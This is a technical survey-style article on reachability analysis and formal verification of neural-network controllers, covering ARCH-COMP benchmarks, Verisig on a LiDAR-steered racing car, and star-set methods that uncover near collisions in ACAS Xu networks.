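# Reachability analysis and verification of neural-network control systems

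## What is proved when a neural network controls a machine

A neural-network control system is a machine controlled by a neural network. Engineers call the physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, the plant, and describe it by equations of motion. The network is the controller. At regular intervals it receives the plant's state, such as its position, speed and angle, and computes a command, such as an acceleration, which stays constant until the network runs again. The time between two runs is the control period. Each command changes the state from which the network computes the next one, so the plant and network form a loop, and safety depends on how that loop behaves over time.

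A simulation of such a loop follows only one starting state, and there are usually infinitely many. Reachability analysis covers them all by computing a set that contains every state the system can enter, from any allowed start, up to a fixed time called the horizon. If the set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe up to the horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write that existing tools typically combine techniques for dynamical systems with techniques for neural networks.

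A proof also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve problems on which developers ran their tools in that year's ARCH-COMP competition. Some have an avoid specification. For example, a rotating rigid body must not enter a certain box of rotation rates and orientations within 3 seconds. Others have a reach specification. For example, a model car that starts near the point (9.5, −4.5) must arrive in a small box around the origin within 10 seconds. One problem has both, with a robot that starts near (3, 3) and must keep clear of a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be in a goal square around the origin when the time is up. To prove the avoid part, a tool has to show that the computed set misses the obstacle at every moment, including the moments between two runs of the network. To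 prove the reach part, it has to show that the whole set lies inside the goal, because if part of the set is outside, the robot may end there.

### Why a fact about the network is not enough

An open-loop property describes one run of the network alone, stating which outputs it gives for certain inputs. A two-neuron example shows how little this establishes about the controlled machine. Let the command be u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This equals −x for every x, so the command always points back towards zero. Let the plant be a point moving along a line with velocity u.

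If the network runs every 0.1 seconds, the next state is x + 0.1u = 0.9x, and the point settles at zero. If it runs every 2.5 seconds, the next state is x + 2.5u = −1.5x, and the point overshoots zero by more each time. The network and its open-loop properties are the same in both cases. Settling at zero is a closed-loop property, a claim about how the plant and network behave together over time, and in this example whether it holds depends only on the control period.

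*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which deals with aircraft collision avoidance, objects that earlier proofs about networks cover input-output properties picked by a human designer and leave out the closed loop. An open-loop check can still establish safety if it is combined with a proof about the plant's dynamics. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that fixes which commands are safe in which states, and a proof from the equations of motion that any controller obeying the rule keeps the plant safe. An open-loop check that the network always obeys the rule then proves that the system is safe for unlimited time.

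### Five seconds behind a braking car

The adaptive cruise control problem from ARCH-COMP, in which one car follows another, gives a numerical example of a closed-loop claim. Each car's acceleration a obeys a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where c is the commanded acceleration, v is the speed and the last term is air drag. The −2a term means that the car takes about half a second to respond to a command. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and outputs the follower's commanded acceleration.

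The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres and the follower between 10 and 11, so the gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The required gap, in metres, is 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The follower starts at 30.2 metres per second or less, so the required gap is initially at most 52.28 metres, and the actual gap exceeds it by at least 26.72 metres. The lead car, travelling at about 32 metres per second, then receives a braking command of −2. The proof must show that, from every start in these ranges, the gap stays above the requirement for 5 seconds, or 50 runs of the network.

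All four tools in the 2026 competition verified this. immrax took 0.120 seconds, JuliaReach 0.492, CROWN-Reach 2.920 and CORA 3.176. However, immrax analyzed a slightly different system, because it models the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. That difference can reverse the result. On a pendulum problem in the same competition, immrax found a violation in its continuous version, while the other three tools verified the original.

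The 5-second horizon is also too short to show that the network brakes in time. Over those 5 seconds the lead car slows by about 9 metres per second. A follower that simply held its speed at 30.2 metres per second from the tightest start would still have a gap of about 67 metres at the end, well within the rule, and would break the rule only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore rules out only a network that speeds up enough to break the rule within 5 seconds.

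Every such claim is relative to a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a broader proposal for AI safety, makes this condition explicit. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. Here, the world model is the plant's equations, the specification is the avoid or reach region, and the verifier is the reachability tool. The paper includes controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars among the cases where engineers have been able to write the world model by hand.

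### Moving a set instead of a point

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, set out the basic algorithm. It starts with the set X of allowed starting states and repeats three steps, once per control period, until the horizon:

1. Compute a set U that contains every command the network can output for states in X.
2. Hold the command constant and move the plant forward through one control period, for all states in X and commands in U, keeping a set that covers every moment in between.
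3. Take the set at the end of the period as the new X.

For nonlinear plants, the reachable sets cannot in general be computed exactly, so the tools compute over-approximations, which contain all the reachable states and usually some others. This keeps the method sound, meaning that a "verified" result is never wrong for the model in question. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show by a short induction that the computed sets contain the true ones. The first computed set is the true starting set. If the computed set at some step contains the true set, the next computed set contains the next true set, because a larger set has a larger image and the error bounds only add states. The containment therefore holds at every step.

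To return "falsified", a tool needs an actual run that breaks the specification. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the specification, it repeats that run with set-based analysis, because an ordinary simulation has no guaranteed error bound. A tool returns "unknown" when it has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### How the error grows

The two-neuron controller, with its 0.1-second period, shows where the extra states come from. If x starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the true set of states shrinks by a tenth at each step and is about [−0.12, 0.12] after 20 steps.

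When the algorithm uses intervals, x in [−r, r] gives u in [−r, r], and this bound is exact. But two separate intervals don't record which command belongs to which state, so the analysis includes the pair x = r and u = r, an outward push at the outer edge, although the network outputs −r there. The next interval is [−1.1r, 1.1r], and after 20 steps it has grown to about ±6.7, some 55 times too wide. Sharper bounds on the network's output would not help, because the bounds are already exact. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) cites published methods that make this assumption, that the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

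A result of "unknown" does not mean that a system is unsafe. If states beyond 5 were dangerous, the interval analysis would return "unknown" even for a system that never gets past 1. Xie and Alanwar say that "unknown" carries no information. In six test cases where 50,000 simulated runs turned up no violation, they found that plain interval arithmetic returned "unknown" every time. For one double-pendulum controller in the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the specification.

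CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded by splitting, cutting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one. CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 and took almost 14 minutes. In the two-neuron example, the width of each piece still grows by a tenth per step, but its centre moves correctly towards zero. Proving that x stays within [−1, 1] for 20 steps takes a minimum of eight equal pieces. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables if every axis is split. The cruise control plant has six state variables, so eight pieces along each axis make 262,144 separate analyses.

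The other remedy is to keep the dependence of u on x, which is lost when a tool stores only an interval of possible values for u. A Taylor model keeps it by representing u as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and moves all terms above a chosen degree into the interval.

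ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there, and Huang and colleagues approximate it with another family of polynomials. In the simplest case the polynomial is a straight line. For inputs in [−r, r], ReLU(x) is always within r/4 of the line x/2 + r/4. Applying this to both neurons gives u = −x ± r/2. The −x in the command now cancels part of the x in the plant, so the next state is 0.9x ± 0.05r, which lies in [−0.95r, 0.95r]. Treating that interval as the range of a fresh variable and repeating the calculation gives a bound of about ±0.36 after 20 steps. This is three times the true width, but the bound does shrink at each step.

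Tools often write the polynomial in terms of the starting state to keep track of dependence across many control periods. If a tool does that here and simply adds up the error intervals, the error in x no longer cancels with the same error in u, and the bound after 20 steps is about ±3.4. Huang and colleagues identify this rapid growth of the interval as a main weakness of earlier Taylor-model methods, and tools differ largely in how they limit it.

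*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) offers an alternative to Taylor models that keeps the linear dependence between plant and controller by carrying shared symbols around the loop. Xie and Alanwar avoid Taylor expansions because each is built around one point and, for functions such as the sigmoid, converges only within a certain distance of that point. They prove that raising the degree does not solve this problem on a wider set. Instead, they use Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole set. This change alone moved the result from "unknown" to "proven" on two of their test loops, for a discrete-time version of the plant.

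### What no algorithm can decide

All of this assumes a fixed horizon. Without one, no algorithm can correctly determine for every neural-network control system whether it can ever enter a given region. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for ReLU networks, even when the plant only copies the command into the state.

Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses the control loop to simulate a two-counter machine. This is a program with two counters and three kinds of instruction besides stop: add one, subtract one, and jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. In the proof, the system's state holds the current line number and the two counters, and each run of the network carries out one instruction. The system reaches the target region exactly when the program stops, so a general method for deciding reachability would also decide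 which programs stop. No such method can therefore exist, even for simple plants and small networks. The proof needs only a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. One hidden layer is enough if it is wide.

For some plants, including those that switch between linear maps, a procedure can check whether the system reaches the target after one step, then after two, and so on. It will eventually stop if the target is reachable, but it may run forever if the target is not. Exact analysis is hard even for a single pass through a ReLU network. Deciding whether some input in one polyhedron leads to an output in another is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

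A proof for a particular system can still cover unlimited time. In the two-neuron example, the straight-line bound shows that one step takes [−1, 1] into [−0.95, 0.95]. Because this lies inside the starting interval, the same bound applies at every later step, and x never leaves [−1, 1]. A set that each step maps into itself is much harder to find for larger systems. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes one method, which replaces the continuous system with a discrete abstraction and reasons about infinite runs of that abstraction. The twelve ARCH-COMP problems require proofs only up to fixed time horizons, the longest of which is 40 seconds.

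## A racing car steered by LiDAR: Verisig and a test on the real vehicle

In 2019 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proved that several neural networks could steer a model racing car round a corner without coming close to a wall, and then tested the same networks on the real car. The networks' only input came from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers produced the proofs with Verisig, a tool their group had built the year before.

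### A neuron as a differential equation

Tools for computing the reachable sets of physical systems existed before anyone used them on neural networks. One of them, Flow\*, encloses the solutions of differential equations in Taylor models. It accepts hybrid systems, which follow differential equations within each mode and can jump between modes, as a heated room does when its thermostat switches the heating on or off. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) rewrites an entire network as a hybrid system so that Flow\* can analyse the network and the plant together.

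The method works for networks with smooth neurons, such as sigmoids. A sigmoid neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a number between 0 and 1. Let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(x), and g satisfies the differential equation g′ = x·g(1 − g). A tool that tracks the solution from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore obtains the neuron's output. The variable t is artificial, and no physical time passes as it increases.

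Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose first input, y₁, lies between 2 and 3 and whose second, y₂, lies between 1 and 2. One neuron forms the sum 0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1. At the lowest inputs the sum is 0.9, so g starts at 0.5 with a slope of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, reaches 0.611 halfway and ends at 0.711. At the highest inputs the sum is 1.4 and g ends at 0.802. The neuron's reachable set is therefore [0.711, 0.802]. A second neuron, with the sum 0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2, ends between 0.711 and 0.818. The network's output, three times the first neuron plus five times the second, lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

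A layer of N neurons becomes one mode with 2N variables, N for the values of g and N for the sums, which stay constant within the mode. When the clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode. The jump computes the next layer's sums from the current values of g, then resets every g to 0.5 and the clock to 0. After the last layer, the jump produces the command, and the plant's equations run for one control period. This translation is exact, so any over-approximation comes from Flow\*.

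Verifying the loop without a time horizon is undecidable in general, but verifying a single pass through a sigmoid network is more tractable. Tarski's algorithm decides any statement about real numbers that uses only polynomials. The sigmoid contains an exponential, but Ivanov and colleagues show how to remove it when the network has one hidden layer and each input lies in an interval. They rescale the inputs so that all weights are whole numbers. A term such as e^(−3y₁−2y₂) then equals z₁³z₂², where z₁ = e^(−y₁) and z₂ = e^(−y₂), and the question involves only polynomials in z₁ and z₂. The proof also requires certain exponentials of the network's constants and the input bounds to be rational, which a tiny adjustment can ensure. The substitution fails with two hidden layers because the second layer takes exponentials of the first layer's outputs. The problem is then decidable if Schanuel's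 conjecture in number theory is true. Verisig relies on Flow\*'s enclosures rather than such a decision procedure, and can return "unknown" even for a network with one hidden layer.

### Mountain Car and a start that fails

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward. A car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. At each step, its position p changes by its velocity v, and v changes by 0.0015u − 0.0025cos(3p), where the network's command u lies between −1 and 1. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. Reaching the top earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 0.1u² points. A network is usually considered to have solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 random starts.

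Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that a network with two layers of 16 neurons earns a reward of at least 90 from every start. The network applies a large force from some starts and a small one from others, so a single set covering all of them would have been too imprecise. They split the range into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them, which took 8 to 24 minutes each. The car needs at most 100 steps from ten of these intervals, and at most 109 and 112 from the other two.

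The proof failed on the last interval, from −0.6 to −0.59. A run from −0.6 then earned a reward of 88, which is a real counterexample. The car must have reached the summit, since only that earns points, but it used too much thrust. The usual test could easily miss this, because it measures only an average and the interval is a twentieth of the starting range. The other starting points in the interval remain undecided. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that few training runs began in that interval, and suggest retraining with more runs from there.

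They also proved that a simulated quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path. The proof took up to an hour for each of 16 pieces, because the network chooses among eight fixed commands. Whenever the computed set crosses the boundary between two commands, Flow\* must follow both, so the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Verifying the racing car also leads to this branching, but for a different reason.

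### Verisig 2.0

By 2020 the group had replaced the artificial clock with a direct calculation. The tool approximated each sigmoid by a Taylor polynomial around the middle of its input range and bounded the error. That error still grew from layer to layer, and *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) introduced two techniques to limit it.

The first, preconditioning, tightens the bounds on slanted sets. When a tool multiplies Taylor models, it must bound the polynomial part with a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. A thin set stretched along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) needs a box of area 4, nearly all of it empty. Verisig 2.0 rotates the coordinates at every layer so that the set lines up with the axes and the box fits more closely.

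The second technique, shrink wrapping, removes the error interval. In the two-neuron example, a polynomial term could cancel later, but an error held in an interval could not. Verisig 2.0 therefore replaces the set with a slightly larger one described only by polynomials when the interval exceeds 1% of the set's total range. This discards information about how the state variables depend on one another, so doing it too often would itself add error.

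The new version also analyses the neurons of a layer in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 21 times over the older Verisig and up to 268 times over ReachNN\*, a rival tool, both on 40 processor cores. On one core, the speed-ups for the same two problems were about 5 and 161 times. The new version was slower than the old one on the smallest Mountain Car network, taking 48 seconds instead of 33. But it verified a Mountain Car network with 200 neurons per layer and an adaptive cruise control problem, both of which had made the older version return "unknown".

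These figures are now dated. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reports faster computation and tighter reachable sets than six other tools, and a 2026 survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, counts the translation of sigmoids into hybrid systems among the field's early works.

### A car that sees only distances

The Mountain Car network receives the exact position and velocity. A network on a real vehicle has to use sensor readings, so a proof needs models of both the sensor and the motion. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) built both models for the F1/10, a tenth-scale racing car, in a corridor with right-angled right turns.

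For the motion they used a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. With position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and steering angle δ, the equations are:

- x′ = v cos θ and y′ = v sin θ
- θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45, where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles
- v′ = 1.633(2.4 − v), so that at constant throttle the speed approaches 2.4 metres per second

The network controls only δ, which it sets ten times a second to a value between −15 and 15 degrees. At full lock the car turns in a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres. The full model also includes a slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Ivanov and colleagues set this angle to zero because most verification tools could not handle the arctangent in its formula, and they saw little effect at low speed.

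A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The model computes the distance along each ray as d/cos φ, where d is the car's perpendicular distance from the wall the ray hits and φ is the angle between the ray and that perpendicular. Near a turn there are four walls, and the angles to the two corners determine which wall each ray hits.

This formula is difficult for a reachability tool to handle. If a wall is 1 metre away and a ray meets it head-on, an error of one degree in the car's heading changes the reading by less than a millimetre. For a ray at 75 degrees from the perpendicular, the same error changes the reading from 3.86 to 4.13 metres. Uncertainty in the car's position and heading also means that a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls. The tool must then follow both cases separately, and in the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially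 with the number of rays.

### What the tool could prove

The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the corridor. It drives for 7 seconds, during which the network runs 70 times, and gets round the corner and about halfway down the next corridor. The specification requires the car never to come within 0.3 metres of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues trained networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, each network having two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They split the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and into narrower ones where that failed.

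With 21 rays, Verisig verified seven of twelve networks, the largest with two layers of 128 neurons each. With 41 rays, it verified only one network, with layers of 64 neurons, and that proof is incomplete because 2 of its 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours. The other 98 took over three hours each on average. With 61 rays, no proof finished. Verisig could therefore handle only about 40 of the LiDAR's 1,081 rays.

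The network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the plant, especially the LiDAR formula, which divides by a cosine and has separate paths for different walls. Network size did not reliably predict verification time. One network with layers of 128 neurons took less time per piece, on average, than any of the verified networks with layers of 64. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large network that responds smoothly to its inputs may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. Verisig 2.0 later cut the time for one piece of a 21-ray problem from 52,021 seconds to 3,654 on a single core, but Ivanov and colleagues did not try more rays.

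### On the real floor

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the one in the model. They gave each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten 7-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof.

| Training and layer size | Networks verified | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
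|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 neurons | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 neurons | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) were safe, compared with 76 of 120 (63%) when they were uncovered. One of the verified networks crashed the car in all ten of its runs with uncovered surfaces.

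The crashes are consistent with the proofs, which cover a model where every ray returns the distance to a wall. A shiny surface can deflect a real ray so that it never comes back, and the network then receives the same reading as if the way were clear. No state of the model produces such a scan, so the proofs don't cover the network's response to it. To test this explanation, Ivanov and colleagues deleted five rays near the corner in simulation. The verified network that had crashed in every real run with the surfaces uncovered was safe in only 24% of simulated runs, while a verified TD3 network was safe in 83%. Ivanov and colleagues also attribute the crashes with the surfaces covered to LiDAR faults, as some reflections remained.

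They also conclude that, without reflections, verification correlates strongly with safe driving, but their counts give little support for this. With the surfaces covered, the seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). How finely the starting range had to be split was a better predictor of safety in the uncovered runs. The five networks verified with 0.5-centimetre pieces were each safe in nine of ten runs, while the two that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces were safe in two of twenty runs between them. This may be because networks that are hard to verify react sharply to small changes in their input. But the first five were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

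### Putting the sensor's faults into the model

If the proof fails to carry over to the real car because the sensor model leaves out faults, those faults can be learned from data. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded runs of the real F1/10 car to train a network that predicts which rays will be lost, given the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan. The model sets those rays to the maximum range. The version used for verification got all 21 rays right in 87% of scans, measured on its training data. For three of four controllers, the share of safe runs in simulation was within 8 percentage points of the share on the real car. The fourth crashed in every real run but was safe in 29% of simulated runs.

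They then added a second network that repairs faulty scans before they reach the controller, and used Verisig to prove that the car rounds the corner safely. The proof was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or some 2.8 years of computing if run one after another. It now allows for reflections, but assumes that they occur where the learned model puts them. Waite and colleagues left a test on the real car to future work.

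Another approach bounds the effect of the faults without modelling them. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use a network to estimate the car's position relative to its path, and measure the estimate's error in simulated runs. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a guarantee. If the largest errors from 1,000 runs are sorted in ascending order, the largest error in a new run from the same distribution has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the 951st. Geng and colleagues compute separate bounds for different parts of the track, because errors are larger near the corner, and pass them to Verisig. In their best result, the simulated car stays 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, with 95% confidence. A simple steering rule replaces the neural controller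 here, so the only network in the loop is the position estimator, which the error bounds represent in the verification.

Cameras are harder to model than LiDAR, because no short formula gives the image from the vehicle's position. Much of the work on cameras uses TaxiNet, a problem in which a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the wing. In 2022 Katz and colleagues trained a generative network on simulated images to stand in for the camera, so that the whole loop could be verified. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object that sets computed through a learned image generator may miss states that the true system can reach.

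In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) leave the images out of the taxiing problem and let the estimates be wrong by any amount up to a bound, in whatever way is worst for the aircraft at each moment. An aircraft that starts on the centreline at 5 metres per second then stays within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds, as long as the bounds cover no more than 99.68% of the errors on test images from a flight simulator. At 99.7% the original steering rule fails, but the same analysis finds other settings of the rule that pass. These percentages are shares of the test-image errors, not probabilities of a safe run. Lin and colleagues also studied a simulated rover whose position error grows while its headlights are off, and computed how long a neural controller could drive it in the dark before a worst-case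 error might cause a collision.

No study described here has verified a controller on a full scan of 1,081 rays, and the racing-car proofs of 2023 and 2025 still use 21. For simple scenes, Estornell and colleagues computed sound reachable sets for networks that take in whole colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, and control simulated pendulums and a pole balanced on a cart. They treat each moving part as a cut-out that shifts and rotates with the state, bound every pixel, and pass those bounds through the network and the plant. Bounding the image takes 26 seconds per time step for a two-armed pendulum. The sets remain useful for several steps and then widen. The method needs a scene that separates cleanly into known parts, and they say that real scenes would require further guarantees that the simulation matches them.

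## Aircraft collision avoidance: NNV, nnenum and backward search from collisions

The racing car's network steered by laser readings, and most of the verification effort went into that sensor. Collision avoidance networks for aircraft receive the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed as plain numbers. They are difficult to verify because two aircraft can approach each other from any direction and at very different speeds. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched this whole range of encounters for one well-known set of networks and found some in which the networks' advice causes a near collision.

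### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one, called the intruder. They use a large table that scores each possible advisory in every state of a grid. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Certified avionics have little memory, and *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports that neural networks can compress the table about 1,000-fold without performing worse in simulation.

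The networks that Bak and Tran studied compress the table of an early prototype, so results about them do not apply to any deployed system. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

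These networks became a standard test for verification tools after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of them. Most later studies also checked open-loop properties. One such property, φ₃, requires a network to advise a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties "sanity checks", because a network can satisfy them all and still lead the aircraft into a collision seconds later.

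### Star sets

A star set consists of all points x = c + Vα for which Cα ≤ d. The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix V are directions, and the coefficients α set how far x lies from the centre along each direction. The inequalities Cα ≤ d limit the coefficients to a polytope. If they only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1, the set is a zonotope.

An affine layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. This maps the star set to another star set with centre Wc + b and directions WV. The inequalities stay the same, so the step is exact and takes little computation.

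ReLU is harder because it can force the tool to split a star. Suppose that a layer has two inputs, α₁ and α₂, each between −1 and 1, and that its three neurons compute α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂ and α₁ + 3. The third sum lies between 2 and 4, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first can be positive or negative, so the tool makes two copies of the star. In one copy it adds the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and keeps the sum. In the other it adds α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and replaces the sum with zero. In both copies α₁ − α₂ can still have either sign, so each copy splits again, which makes four stars. Each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of stars. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ stars, although the inequalities from earlier splits often settle the signs of later neurons.

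### NNV and nnenum

The *NNV* tool (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) offers exact and approximate analysis with star sets. The exact mode splits as described above. The approximate mode keeps a single star and gives each undecided neuron a new coefficient β for its output. For the sum s = α₁ + α₂, which lies between −2 and 2, the new inequalities are β ≥ 0, β ≥ s and β ≤ s/2 + 1. They enclose the graph of ReLU in a triangle, which also contains outputs that ReLU cannot produce. At s = 0, for example, β can be anything from 0 to 1, although the true output is 0.

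Tran and colleagues checked φ₃ on all 45 networks. The exact mode took 1,371 seconds in total and found that 42 satisfy the property and three violate it. The approximate mode took 52 seconds and proved the property for 29 of the 42. Zonotopes took 3 seconds but proved it for only two. Reluplex, the 2017 tool, needed 28,454 seconds. Exact analysis can still be too slow. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that it failed to finish within 48 hours on three of the networks for another property.

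Stanley Bak's tool nnenum, published in 2021, combines fast approximation with precise splitting. It starts with a coarse over-approximation, and if that set contains no forbidden output, the proof is complete. Otherwise nnenum splits the set at a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and tries again on each part, where fewer neurons are undecided. Computation time therefore grows exponentially only where the coarse analysis fails.

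All these ACAS Xu results are open-loop. For a closed loop, NNV alternates between computing reachable sets for the network and for the plant. With a linear plant, the same coefficients α describe both the state and the command, so NNV keeps the link between them that interval analysis lost in the two-neuron example. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA's zonotopes and can only over-approximate the reachable set.

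Tran and colleagues tested the closed-loop analysis on adaptive cruise control, with harder braking and a smaller starting gap than in the 2026 competition. With a linear plant that ignored air drag, the follower kept a safe distance if the lead car started at 29 to 30 metres per second, but not if it started below 27. With a continuous model that included drag, every range of starting speeds they tried was unsafe. They found this surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained on the linear model. Drag slows each car by less than a quarter of a metre per second over the 5 seconds, so even a small change to the plant can invalidate a safety proof.

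The 2020 version of NNV handled feedforward and convolutional networks. Version 2.0 followed in 2023, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) also lists support for recurrent networks, image segmentation networks and neural differential equations. The latest version, NNV3, adds support for graph neural networks, video and errors in a network's weights, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

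### Searching backward from a collision

Earlier researchers had used NNV and nnenum on the closed ACAS Xu loop, but only for particular scenarios with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran wanted to cover every encounter for which the designers had trained the networks. In these encounters, two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. The aircraft that follows the networks' advice flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they have no vertical separation.

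Bak and Tran make assumptions that favour the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. They check for collisions once per second, when the network runs. A real system would face worse conditions, so any collision found under these assumptions is caused by the advisories themselves.

The method first changes the system by rounding the state to a grid before each run of the network. In the first attempt, the grid steps were 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs. The tool finds the advice for a grid cell by running the network once, so the method works for networks of any size or type.

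The search then uses backward reachability, which computes the earlier states that can lead to a given set:

1. Divide all collision states into pieces, each a star set of positions and velocities together with the last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces.
2. Move a piece one second into the past. During a turn at a fixed rate, the velocity vector rotates steadily, which makes the equations of motion linear. A single matrix multiplication therefore gives the exact set of earlier states.
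3. Run the network on every grid cell that this earlier set touches, and keep only the cells where it gives the advisory that step 2 assumed.
4. If no cells remain, the piece is unreachable. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can go from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the remaining states.

The method is sound for the rounded system. Any path to a collision ends in one of the pieces, and each backward step keeps the path's previous state, so the search eventually reaches the path's start.

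When the search finds such a path, Bak and Tran take a starting state from it and simulate the original system without rounding. If the simulation also ends in a collision, they have a real counterexample. If not, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. They prove that this loop eventually either proves a rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one. If all the starting states in a small ball lead to a collision through the same advisories, the collision states they reach also fill some volume, and a fine enough grid has a piece inside that volume. For collisions that occur only from isolated starting states, the proof relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, and the loop could take impractically long.

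A collision found by the search occurs with the original networks, but a safety proof holds only for the rounded version. An operator relying on the proof would therefore have to fly with the rounding in place.

### The collisions

When Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for all speeds, they usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute, on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one case, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approaches an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear, and 56 seconds later the two are 309 feet apart. They suggest that a longer range might fix this.

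In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approaches from behind. The two aircraft would pass more than 4,200 feet apart if both flew straight, but the network advises a long right turn that takes the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they come within 254 feet of each other. The usual evaluation of such systems compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions of this kind.

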